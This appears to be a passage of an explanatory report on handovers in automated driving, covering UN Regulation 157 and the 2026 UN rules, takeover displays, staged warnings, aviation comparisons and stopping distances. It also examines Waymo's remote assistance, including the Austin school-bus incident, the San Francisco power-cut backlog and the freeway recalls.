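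The FAA has meanwhile ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, smaller jets designed for a crew of two. The exemption covered about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). These aircraft have needed two pilots since 29 September 2026, according to *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026).

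## How should a handover to a person on board be designed?

A car should keep driving until it has good evidence that its driver is ready, and stop by itself if it doesn't get that evidence. Displays, warnings and explanations make a good takeover more likely, but some drivers will always be too slow and a few won't respond at all.

An ordinary handover illustrates the choices a designer has to make. A car with conditional automation is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway that ends in two kilometres. The driver will have to take over in 55 seconds, but she is reading on a tablet in her hands. The car's map shows where the motorway ends, so there is time to prepare her.

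Two sets of UN rules are relevant to what happens next. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars of this kind and sets several time limits in seconds. The rules that a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 cover many more kinds of automated driving. Japan's representative told the forum that these newer rules rely more on manufacturers' safety management, safety arguments and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

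The new rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft, numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object to it.

### What the car shows while it drives

The driver may read on a tablet until she has to take over, but she will still look up now and then. The simplest display shows her whether the automation is on. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, a proposed explanation for the UN guidance suggests ambient lighting, dashboard symbols or a change of dashboard colour. She can notice a coloured light without putting down the tablet, but it won't show her where the other vehicles are.

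A more informative display draws boxes around the vehicles and people the car has detected, and a line along the car's planned path. The boxes help the driver perceive the scene, and the line helps her predict what the car will do. If the line bends around a stopped lorry, she can see that the car is planning to steer around it.

Vibration could inform a person on board without making them look up. Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, first tested which vibration patterns people could tell apart, then used such cues to describe five road and traffic situations to people in a simulated self-driving car. The participants were playing Fruit Ninja, a game that occupies the eyes and hands. Those who received the cues answered more questions about the traffic correctly than those who did not. They played the game as well as the others and did not find the cues disruptive.

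They also looked up at the road less often. That is a benefit if the vibrations convey everything they need to know, but they would be less likely to notice something the car had missed. The experiment measured awareness and glances, so it can't show whether the cues would lead to better takeovers.

### Why takeover requests can't help in a silent failure

The automation itself has to produce a takeover request. It must detect the hazard, or at least detect that its sensors aren't working properly, and then determine that it can't handle the situation. In a silent failure one of these steps has gone wrong, so the car never issues the request. A louder alarm or a longer time budget doesn't help, because both start with the request. Regulation 157 requires a request when the car detects an event it can't handle, but this doesn't cover events the car fails to detect.

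One of the two remaining protections is a second system that can detect hazards the first has missed. If each system misses one hazard in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. But their mistakes may be related, for example because fog blinds both. If the second system misses one in ten of the hazards that the first misses, both will miss one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many. The second system therefore needs different sensors or software. It also has to be switched on, unlike Volvo's emergency braking in the Uber crash at Tempe.

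The other protection is a person who is watching. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether displays on the windscreen could help that person notice a silent failure. The 48 participants, aged 23 to 42, supervised a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed in a city, half of them by day and half at night. Each encountered six silent failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

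There were four versions of the display, with 12 drivers each:

- no added information
- boxes around the objects the car had detected
- a green line showing where the car would go in the next 3 to 5 seconds
- both the boxes and the line.

When the car failed to account for a pedestrian, the display left out the box marking the pedestrian, drew a path that ran into the pedestrian, or did both. There was no alarm, so drivers had to notice the mismatch themselves and steer or brake.

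The researchers then split each display's association with successful takeovers into the part accounted for by drivers' ratings of their own awareness and the remainder. The last column of the table shows their sum.

| Display, compared with none | Self-rated awareness | Trust in the car | Takeover success, through awareness | Takeover success, remainder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | +0.61 | No clear change | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.44 |
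| Path | No clear change | +15.5 | +0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | No clear change | +20.8 | +0.21 | −0.02 | +0.19 |

Drivers' awareness ratings averaged 5.2 and went up to 7, so a rise of 0.61 is noticeable. Trust scores ranged from 0 to 91. The three takeover columns are in units of the statistical model, not percentages. In that model, all three displays raised awareness, but only the boxes did so in the direct comparisons in the second column.

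Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays help by improving awareness. This is plausible for the boxes, but the evidence is weaker than the "through awareness" column suggests. None of the remaining effects was statistically significant, and for the path display the effect through awareness and the remaining effect cancel out. Drivers also rated their awareness after each event. Those who had just braked in time may well have remembered understanding the situation, so part of the link could exist because success raised the ratings.

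The conditions affected drivers more clearly than the displays did. Drivers took over 0.59 seconds later at night than by day, and 1.06 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible from the start than when something hid it at first. The reported results for awareness at night conflict, since it is slightly lower in the tables but described as higher in the discussion.

A takeover in this experiment also counted as successful as soon as the driver started to steer or brake, and the simulator then skipped the rest of the event. On average, drivers acted about 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h a car covers 15 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, so a driver who acted only slightly later than average might still have hit the pedestrian.

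These drivers had practised with one silent failure and then met six more in one session, so they were probably more suspicious of the car than an owner would be after a year without trouble. Even for them, a missing box is a poor signal. The driver has to see the pedestrian to notice that the box isn't there, and by then she no longer needs the display. A planned path drawn through the pedestrian is easier to notice. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path on the windscreen did improve takeovers in silent failures, so the question is still open.

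None of this can help the driver with the tablet, because she isn't looking through the windscreen. A designer who lets drivers read has to deal with silent failures in the automation itself.

### Checking whether the driver can respond

Before the car sends a takeover request, it has to check only that the driver could respond. Regulation 157 requires her to be in her seat with the belt fastened. The car must also have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't, it must warn her immediately. If she doesn't respond to the warning within 15 seconds, the car must send a takeover request.

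A driver who falls asleep just after her last sign of activity could therefore be asleep for 45 seconds before the request, and for another 10 before the car has to be able to start stopping. At 130 km/h, the car travels almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. Her sleep does no harm while the automation is working properly, but if she suddenly has to take over in the 29th second, she will already have been asleep for almost half a minute. A car can do better than the rule by treating closed eyes as a warning sign immediately.

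After requesting a handover, the car needs to check whether the driver is paying attention. The UN guidance on the 2026 rules defines zones where a driver might need to look, including the windscreen, the mirrors and the instruments. It allows for one zone being enough in some situations. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, have proposed stricter conditions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under their proposal, the driver would have to be in a position to use the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover, and the car could check her gaze across several zones.

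That proposal fits the evidence better. A driver about to change lanes has to look in a mirror, and looking straight ahead doesn't prepare her for the lane change. A sensible pattern of glances doesn't prove that she has understood the traffic, but a camera can at least detect when she hasn't looked.

In supervised cars, the camera has a different job, which is to keep the driver watching the whole time. The UN rules on driver assistance, published in EUR-Lex, allow only automated driving systems to let the driver disengage from driving. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky technology*, ETSC disputes that requiring drivers to be "visually engaged" is an adequate safeguard. Its specialist Frank Mütze argues that people can't monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. The vigilance research supports him on monitoring, and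 a camera that keeps a driver's eyes on the road can't stop her mind from wandering.

### Warning the driver in stages

With 55 seconds left, a chime and a message saying that the motorway ends in two kilometres would let the driver finish her paragraph and put the tablet down. The takeover request can follow, and if she has already looked up by then, it only confirms what she knows.

Canada and the other sponsors want the 2026 rules to state that an advance notice does not start the handover. Otherwise a manufacturer might leave out the notice, because starting the handover early could also bring other duties into effect early. The sponsors also want warnings that appeal to more than one sense and grow stronger if the driver isn't re-engaging as expected.

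Regulation 157 requires the warning to combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Within 4 seconds the warning must become more intense and, unless the car has stopped, include a vibration. Pandey cites two studies that support combining signals, both of which compared sight, sound and touch singly and together. In one, urgent signals to several senses produced faster takeovers. In the other, all three together worked best and a visual signal alone worked worst. A driver who is reading with headphones on may miss a light and a sound, but she is unlikely to miss a vibrating seat as well.

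The car can also stop what she is doing if she is doing it on a screen the car controls. Regulation 157 requires the car to suspend films, games and other activities on its own displays when it sends the request. The proposed amendment to the 2026 rules would require the same. Neither covers the tablet in this driver's hands, which is likely to slow her takeover. Linking drivers' devices to the car would partly solve this problem, but only for people who agree to connect them.

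Airliners have more things to warn about, so their designers rank the alerts. Certification rules for large aircraft distinguish three classes:

| Class | What the crew must do | Usual colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice at once and act at once | Red |
| Caution | Notice at once and act soon | Amber |
| Advisory | Be aware; action may follow later | Any colour except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the flight crew through at least two senses, much like a takeover request in a car. The alerting system also holds back many less serious alerts during take-off, when looking down at a minor fault could be more dangerous than the fault itself.

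Ranking alerts works well for one fault at a time. When damage spreads, as on Qantas 32, a single cause can set off dozens of alerts, and the screen orders them by priorities that designers chose for each fault separately. Ranking can also hide an important alert. On flight 1549, ground proximity warnings had priority over the low-speed warning. That makes sense for a crew about to fly into a hill by mistake, but this crew was descending to the river on purpose and needed to know that its speed was too low.

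If a car's takeover request, seat-belt reminder and low-battery message use similar chimes, the driver has to look at a screen to tell which one it is. Giving the takeover request a sound used for nothing else avoids this.

### Saying why

A driver who knows the reason for a takeover request knows where to look. If the message is "motorway ends", she can look at the signs and the exit, while "system limit reached" describes only the car. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations improved trust, awareness and the quality of takeovers, especially when they accompanied a takeover request.

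The explanation has to be short. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 12-word sentence takes almost 5 seconds, which is half the time available if the driver has 10 seconds to take over. "Lane closed" takes less than one second. A longer explanation belongs in the advance notice, or on a screen after the driver has taken over.

The handover message also has to be accurate. The car's diagnosis may be wrong for the same reason that it needs help. If it mistakes low sun on the camera for a fault, it might report a sensor failure when the real danger is a queue of traffic hidden in the glare. When the cause is uncertain, the message should include only what is certain, such as "can't see ahead". Pilots did worse with inaccurate icing advice than with none, which illustrates how readily people follow a confident instruction.

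### Making clear who is in control

When the driver puts her hands on the wheel, she may believe she is steering while the car still is, which wastes a little time. She may also let go a moment after the car has handed over, which can leave nobody steering.

Under Regulation 157, taking hold of the wheel ends a takeover request only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking her gaze. This keeps a sleeping driver from taking control by accident. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes a similar duty in the 2026 rules. The rules use the term "fallback user" for a person who has to be ready to take over, and the car must verify that this person is ready before a handover.

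A driver may also ask for control. The sponsors of the proposed amendments worry that someone could read the existing text as requiring the car to start a handover whenever she asks, even if she isn't fit to drive. They want the car to check first that she is available. A driver who has seen a danger the car has missed needs to take over faster, and under Regulation 157 she can still override the automation by steering or braking hard enough.

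The car then has to show her that the change has happened. Evidence from aviation suggests that a label is an unreliable way to do this. Short labels at the top of each airline pilot's main display name the modes that control thrust and flight path, and an outline appears around a new label for about ten seconds. In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots as they flew an hour-long scenario in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight readings much more than at the labels. They often failed to check the modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes. Some read a label correctly but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft.

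A display that shows the consequence of a mode would help with the last of these problems. "Speed not controlled" is harder to misread than an abbreviation. For the other problems, designers need a signal that doesn't depend on where the pilot is looking. Many airlines also require pilots to read mode changes aloud, so if one pilot sees a change, both hear about it.

Two people can also be unsure which of them is flying. On most Boeing airliners, a linkage connects the two control columns, so each pilot feels the other's movements. The sidesticks on Airbus airliners move independently. If both pilots use them, the computers add the two inputs, up to the limit of a single stick. If one pilot pushes while the other pulls equally hard, the inputs cancel out and the aircraft does not respond. Lights and a voice saying "dual input" alert the crew, and either pilot can take sole control by holding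 down a button.

Linked controls would have let the other pilots on Air France 447 feel that the stick was back. Some newer aircraft, such as the Gulfstream G500, use motors to link their sidesticks for this reason. But a pilot who feels a force on the controls can't always tell where it comes from. In 2022 the pilots of an Air France Boeing 777 approaching Paris moved their linked columns against each other, hard enough to disconnect them briefly, and told air traffic control that the aircraft was not responding. Pilots with linked controls therefore still need a clear spoken handover, in which one says "I have control" and the other confirms it.

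### Helping through the first seconds

After the driver on the motorway takes the wheel, her steering may take more than half a minute to settle. The car can hand over all at once, which makes the change obvious but leaves her without help when she is least steady, or it can reduce its steering gradually as she takes over.

Canada and the other sponsors favour the gradual method. Under their proposal, the car would keep control until the handover is complete, reduce its steering and braking as the driver takes over, and increase them again if the reduction is making the car unsafe. It would abandon the handover if the driver were not suitably engaged by the end of the time allowed. The prediction model that Sun and colleagues tested could help a car recognise a poor takeover early enough to do this.

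Gradual handover makes it harder to tell who is in control. A driver who feels the wheel steering with her may think the automation is still on and relax. As with shared steering, the car may also resist her when she is right. A sensible compromise would let the assistance fade over a few seconds, give way at once to a strong, deliberate movement, and end with a distinct sound and light. Emergency braking and lane-departure warnings can stay on after that, because they act only when something is going wrong. This arrangement is plausible but needs testing with drivers who have been away from the controls for an hour. In the experiment by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, the handovers were six minutes apart.

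### Stopping when nobody responds

If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The 2026 rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate because a car stopped on a motorway is still at risk.

Under Regulation 157, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the takeover request before starting this stopping manoeuvre, but it may start immediately after a severe failure. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared and must turn on its hazard lights. The driver can still take over during the stop. For a planned event such as the end of the motorway, the car must send its request early enough to stop before reaching it if the driver does not take over.

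These figures determine how far ahead the car must know about the event. If it keeps a constant speed v while waiting for t seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs

distance = v × t + v² ÷ 8

with v in metres per second and the distance in metres.

| Time allowed for the driver | Distance needed at 60 km/h | Distance needed at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 201 metres | 524 metres |
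| 20 seconds | 368 metres | 885 metres |
| 25.7 seconds | 463 metres | 1,091 metres |
| 40 seconds | 701 metres | 1,607 metres |

The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried handovers took 25.7 seconds to take over. If the route is known in advance, a car travelling at 130 km/h can allow that much time by sending its request 1.1 kilometres before the motorway ends, so there is no reason to give the driver only the legal minimum.

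An unexpected obstacle, by contrast, can leave too little time for a handover. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects an obstacle 200 metres ahead, it needs 163 metres to stop at this rate, so it can wait only about a second before braking, and asking the driver to take over would waste that second. The sponsors of the amendments want the rules to require a car to go straight to its own fallback in such cases.

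Slowing down during the request also helps. If the car at 130 km/h brakes very gently, at 1 metre per second squared, during the 10 seconds it waits, the total distance falls from 524 to 396 metres. The driver also takes over at 94 km/h instead of 130, which gives her more time for everything she has to do next. Regulation 157 allows the car to slow down in this period. But a car that slows for no visible reason can surprise the driver behind.

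Where the car stops matters as well. Braking in its own lane is the simplest manoeuvre and needs the fewest working sensors, but it can leave a stationary car in front of fast traffic. Moving to the hard shoulder is safer for the people on board if the car can detect traffic behind it and still steer reliably. Later amendments to Regulation 157 allow lane changes for this purpose. After a severe failure the car may be unable to change lanes, so its designers need to provide both manoeuvres and a rule for choosing between them.

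The 2026 rules don't fully settle what should happen after the car stops. In September, Britain asked the UN working group what a car must do next and whether its automation should then be switched off. Someone, possibly a remote helper, also has to find out whether the driver is ill.

### How the limits compare with what people can do

Ten seconds is more than enough time for most alert drivers to start steering or braking, since the pooled average for an urgent takeover was 2.72 seconds. It is a short time in which to understand the surrounding traffic. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, people's knowledge of where the other cars were levelled off after 7 to 12 seconds of looking, and this driver has to notice the request and put down her tablet before she can start looking. Her steering would also still be unsettled when the 10 seconds ended. If she has to change lanes straight away,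 the legal minimum may not give her enough time to prepare to do it well.

The rule is safer than this comparison suggests because the 10 seconds are a minimum, and the car keeps driving itself until the driver takes over. If she doesn't, it stops. The greater danger is a driver who responds quickly, passes the check on her hands and eyes, and then makes a bad lane change. Allowing more time doesn't protect her, because she has already ended the request by taking over.

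The Scottish Law Commission proposed a different standard for these requests in Britain, under which the driver would get a clear signal to several senses and sufficient time to gain situation awareness. This describes what the driver needs better than a number of seconds does, but the manufacturer then has to show how long its customers take to gain that awareness. The 2026 UN rules place a similar burden on manufacturers' safety arguments. A claim about awareness is harder for a regulator to check than a 10-second timer, because checking it requires good experiments.

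### False alarms and false confidence

Each unnecessary warning makes the next one less convincing. Suppose a car needs its driver once in 1,000 hours. A sensitive version catches 99 per cent of these events but also sends 20 unnecessary requests every 1,000 hours. A stricter version catches 95 per cent and sends two unnecessary requests. If false alarms have made drivers of the sensitive car respond promptly only 70 per cent of the time, they handle 69 per cent of the real events properly. If drivers of the stricter car respond promptly 95 per cent of the time, they handle 90 per cent. The stricter car is safer in this example, although it fails to detect five times as many events.

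The numbers are invented, and a car that can stop by itself would protect many of the drivers who don't respond. But a false takeover request, unlike other false alarms, also makes a person take control of a car that was driving safely.

People turn off warnings that annoy them. Pandey cites an experiment in which drivers found warnings that used more senses more urgent and, to a lesser extent, more annoying. This favours keeping the full combination of light, sound and vibration for takeover requests and using something milder for advance notices. EU rules for distraction warnings, in a text from the Council of the EU, require the system to come back on each time the driver starts the car. A driver who turns it off in irritation therefore doesn't lose the protection permanently, but a driver with a badly tuned system has to turn it off again on every trip.

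False confidence is harder to detect than annoyance, because people who have it don't complain. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers rated their trust in the car just after each event in which it failed to deal with a hazard. Those who could see its planned path trusted it more than those who were shown nothing, though the display had no clear effect on how well they took over. Some of that trust may have been reasonable, since a car is easier to supervise when drivers can see what it is about to do. But a manufacturer that only asked customers whether they felt informed would have judged the display a success.

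Testing what drivers know is more informative than asking how well informed they feel. Pandey questioned participants about the traffic around them, so a person who felt well informed but wasn't would have scored badly. Designers can test any display the same way by blanking the screen without warning, asking drivers where the nearest car is and what it is about to do, and comparing their answers with how confident they were. A display that raises confidence more than accuracy is likely to do harm when the car fails without alerting the driver.

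## Can a person help from a distance?

A person at a distance can help a vehicle that has stopped in a safe place and can wait for an answer. Remote assistance therefore works much better for a blocked street or a confusing sign than for a crash two seconds away. It fails if the vehicle doesn't request help, if nobody is free to answer or if the answer is wrong. Waymo's robotaxis have had trouble with wrong and late answers since December 2025, and in several freeway incidents they may not have requested help.

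### How a car asks for advice

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a lorry that has stopped in its lane. The lorry may be waiting in traffic or unloading, and the car's software can't determine which. A request for remote assistance then goes roughly like this:

1. The car slows down or stops behind the lorry.
2. It sends a question to an assistance centre, with pictures from its cameras.
3. An assistant who is free looks at the pictures and sees the lorry driver carrying boxes into a shop.
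4. The assistant answers that the lorry is parked, or suggests a path around it.
5. The car compares the answer with what its sensors detect. It drives round the lorry if the way is clear, and otherwise stays where it is.

According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of the American industry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, remote assistants give guidance, approvals or clarifications. Sometimes their only task is to confirm a plan the car has already made.

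A car's level of automation also depends on what it does while it waits for help. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that a car belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition in the meantime. If it pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. A car that blocks a junction until someone answers depends on that person, even though nobody is in the driver's seat.

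### Driving from a distance

A remote assistant can give one answer and move on to another car, but a remote driver controls a car directly and has to give it her full attention, making continual corrections. Each correction is based on a picture that is already slightly old, and the command takes more time to reach the car.

Suppose the picture takes 300 milliseconds to reach the remote driver and her command takes 80 milliseconds to reach the car. In that time the car moves 1.7 metres at 10 mph and about 5 metres at 30 mph, not counting her reaction time. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

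People can adapt to a delay by slowing down. In experiments with remote-controlled mechanical arms in the 1960s, people who faced delays of a second or more made a small movement, waited to see the result and then made the next one. This method works for picking up a block and would work for backing a stranded car out of a junction, but it would not work in moving traffic.

A remote driver also lacks the physical cues that people on board have. She can't feel the car begin to slide or the steering pull to one side after a tyre bursts. She may not hear a siren unless the car has microphones, and she can't lean forward to see past a parked van. Designers can restore some of these cues with sound or a vibrating seat, but a cue that arrives late may mislead her. The missing cues matter less under a low speed limit, because the car can stop within a few metres.

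Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. At that speed, they can move a stuck car but can't rescue one from an emergency.

### What seven companies disclosed

Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. All seven replied but refused to say how often their vehicles need help.

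Waymo disclosed that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The American staff include an emergency team that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

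The companies also reported how long a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the assistant. A dash means Markey's office published no figure.

| Company | Usual one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | — |
| Waymo, assistants overseas | 250 | — |
| Nuro | 200 | — |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | — |
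| Zoox | — | 333 |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office criticised Waymo for employing people overseas, because the extra distance adds delay. Waymo had argued that network quality matters more than distance. Distance probably explains much of the difference in delay, since light in an optical fibre takes about 60 milliseconds to cover the roughly 12,000 kilometres between the Philippines and Arizona. But an extra tenth of a second hardly matters to someone who needs many seconds to look at a picture and answer a question about a parked lorry. It matters far more in remote driving, so Tesla's missing figures are the most important gap in the table.

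A picture can still be out of date by the time the car acts on the answer. If the assistant takes 20 seconds to reply, a pedestrian who was on the pavement may be in the road. The car's own sensors have to deal with anything that changes that quickly, however fast the network is.

The office also objected that Waymo's overseas assistants need only a local driving licence, not an American one. Assistants need to know the traffic rules where the car is. They could learn those rules without an American licence, but the company would have to test them on the rules, since no driving examiner has.

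The refusal to disclose how often cars ask for help makes it hard to judge whether 70 assistants are enough. If each answer takes 30 seconds and all 3,000 cars are on the road, the assistants can handle at most about one request per car every 21 minutes. The cars presumably ask less often than that on an ordinary day, or the queue would never clear, but outsiders don't know how much less often, so they can't tell how much capacity is left for an unusual day.

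### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. It had its red lights flashing and its two arms with stop signs extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistance request with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

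The answer was plainly wrong, but the NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave it. Its preliminary account leaves out what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer and what checks the car made before it moved. It was clear and daylight, so darkness or rain can't have been the reason.

Some explanations are plausible but unproven. The three cars passed between the Waymo and the bus, so they may have hidden the lights or the stop arms in the pictures. Seeing other drivers go past could also have suggested to the assistant that the bus wasn't holding up traffic. Or the assistant may have misunderstood the question, which combines two questions in one. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car could not distinguish between the two answers.

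Markey's office raised two other possibilities, that the assistant had no American driving licence or that a slow connection had delivered old information. Neither fits the known facts well. The office was mainly concerned about the licences of Waymo's overseas staff, and this assistant was in Michigan. The bus's signals seem to have been on from before the Waymo stopped until after it drove off, so a picture a quarter of a second old would have shown them on too. A frozen or much older picture could still have misled the assistant.

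The incident also casts doubt on all seven companies' assurance to Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system can reject an assistant's suggestion "if it deems it appropriate". But the car requested help because its software was uncertain about the bus. If the software checks the assistant's answer against the same uncertain perception, it has little basis for rejecting that answer. A useful check needs other evidence, such as a view from a second camera or a map of school bus stops.

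The Waymo had correctly stopped before it sent its question. The wrong answer, "No", sent it past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting for perhaps another minute. A designer could therefore require more evidence to release a car from a safe stop than to keep it there. The car could send separate questions about whether any red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, and wait unless both answers are "No". A second assistant could confirm the answers, but might well make the same mistake if their view were blocked in the same way.

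### Is the school-bus problem fixed?

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the January incident, and Waymo had traced the earlier cases to its software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives Waymo's explanation. The cars are designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August 2025, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

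Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and knew of 12 traffic citations. The January incident happened eight weeks later and involved an assistant's answer, so the recall's explanation doesn't fully account for it.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. It is unclear how many of these violations involved a remote assistant. If most did, better software for recognising buses would help only if it also reduced the number of questions sent to assistants or caught their wrong answers.

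Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months and warns against guessing at the causes before then. He also says the school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when school buses were active, a precaution that didn't depend on knowing the cause, and Waymo refused.

### Too many questions in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars still sometimes sent an assistant requests to confirm that it was safe to go.

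Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. So many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in stages.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Waymo has not published how long an answer takes or how often the cars asked, so the following numbers are assumptions. If 70 assistants take 30 seconds per answer, they can clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once every five minutes, they send 200 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 60 a minute.

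| Time since the surge began | Requests sent | Requests answered | Still waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 200 | 140 | 60 | 26 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 4 minutes 17 seconds |

The table assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, which is somewhat too pessimistic because a car that is already waiting doesn't send a second request. If each of the 1,000 cars drives for five minutes after an answer before it sends another request, the queue levels off at about 230 cars, each waiting about 100 seconds. But stationary cars block other cars, including other robotaxis, which may then need help too, and that could make the queue longer again.

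The assistants were probably overwhelmed because too many questions came at once, even though the average load over the day can look manageable. If every one of the 7,000 dark signals had prompted a question, 70 assistants could have answered them all in 50 minutes at 30 seconds each.

Delays also get worse before demand reaches the limit, because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. If answer times vary randomly around an average of 30 seconds, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of less than half a second with 600 cars. Adding 15 per cent more cars, for a total of 690, raises the average wait to about 26 seconds. A company that measured waiting times on ordinary days could easily conclude that it had plenty of staff, even if it had too few for busier days.

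Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle the "fan-out". If each car needs 30 seconds of help every five minutes, one assistant can keep up with ten cars at most. If each car needs that help only once an hour, the limit is 120. The number depends on the conditions as much as on the assistant, so someone who can easily look after 43 cars on a quiet Saturday may be unable to look after 15 during a power outage.

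This limit also affects expansion. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. To keep one assistant for every 43 cars, Waymo would need about 470 on duty at a time. It could manage with fewer only if the cars sent fewer requests for help, even on the worst day.

### Keeping the queue short

After the power cut, Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so that they would pass through traffic lights that had lost power more decisively and ask remote assistants for confirmation less often. Waymo described the confirmation checks as a precaution from early in its deployment that no longer suited the size of its fleet. Removing checks shortens the queue of requests, but each check existed because someone thought the car might decide wrongly. Waymo should therefore compare the decisions its cars now make alone with those that assistants used to correct.

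Smith speculated that companies may also be bad at sorting requests and assigning them to staff. He saw pictures of robotaxis blocking one another. If ten cars are stuck behind one at a junction, answering the front car's request first may free them all, while answering the others first achieves nothing. Staff can't tell which request to answer first if their centre treats each car separately.

Where a car waits also matters. A car that can pull over to the kerb can wait four minutes without harming anyone, but one stopped in the middle of a junction may block an ambulance. Designers could therefore limit how long a car waits in traffic before it must move itself to a safer place. They would have to design that manoeuvre for a blocked street with no working lights, because cars will need it most there.

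Extra staff help only if they are available before the queue grows, which is David Woods's point about reserves. In a power cut, for example, a company could watch for signs such as several traffic lights that have gone out in one district, then call in trained staff and stop accepting new passengers there while most cars are still moving. Smith also points out that a power cut could bring down the mobile network, in which case no number of assistants would be enough.

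The remedy for Austin makes this problem harder, because if two assistants have to agree on each answer, 70 people can clear only 70 requests a minute instead of 140. It makes sense to ask for a second opinion only when a wrong answer could injure someone, and to let the car wait in those cases.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. By the following November it had recalled cars twice because they drove into closed lanes.

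| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, passing between the cones |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to update the software of 3,871 recalled cars; freeway rides resume on 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
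| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways; Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

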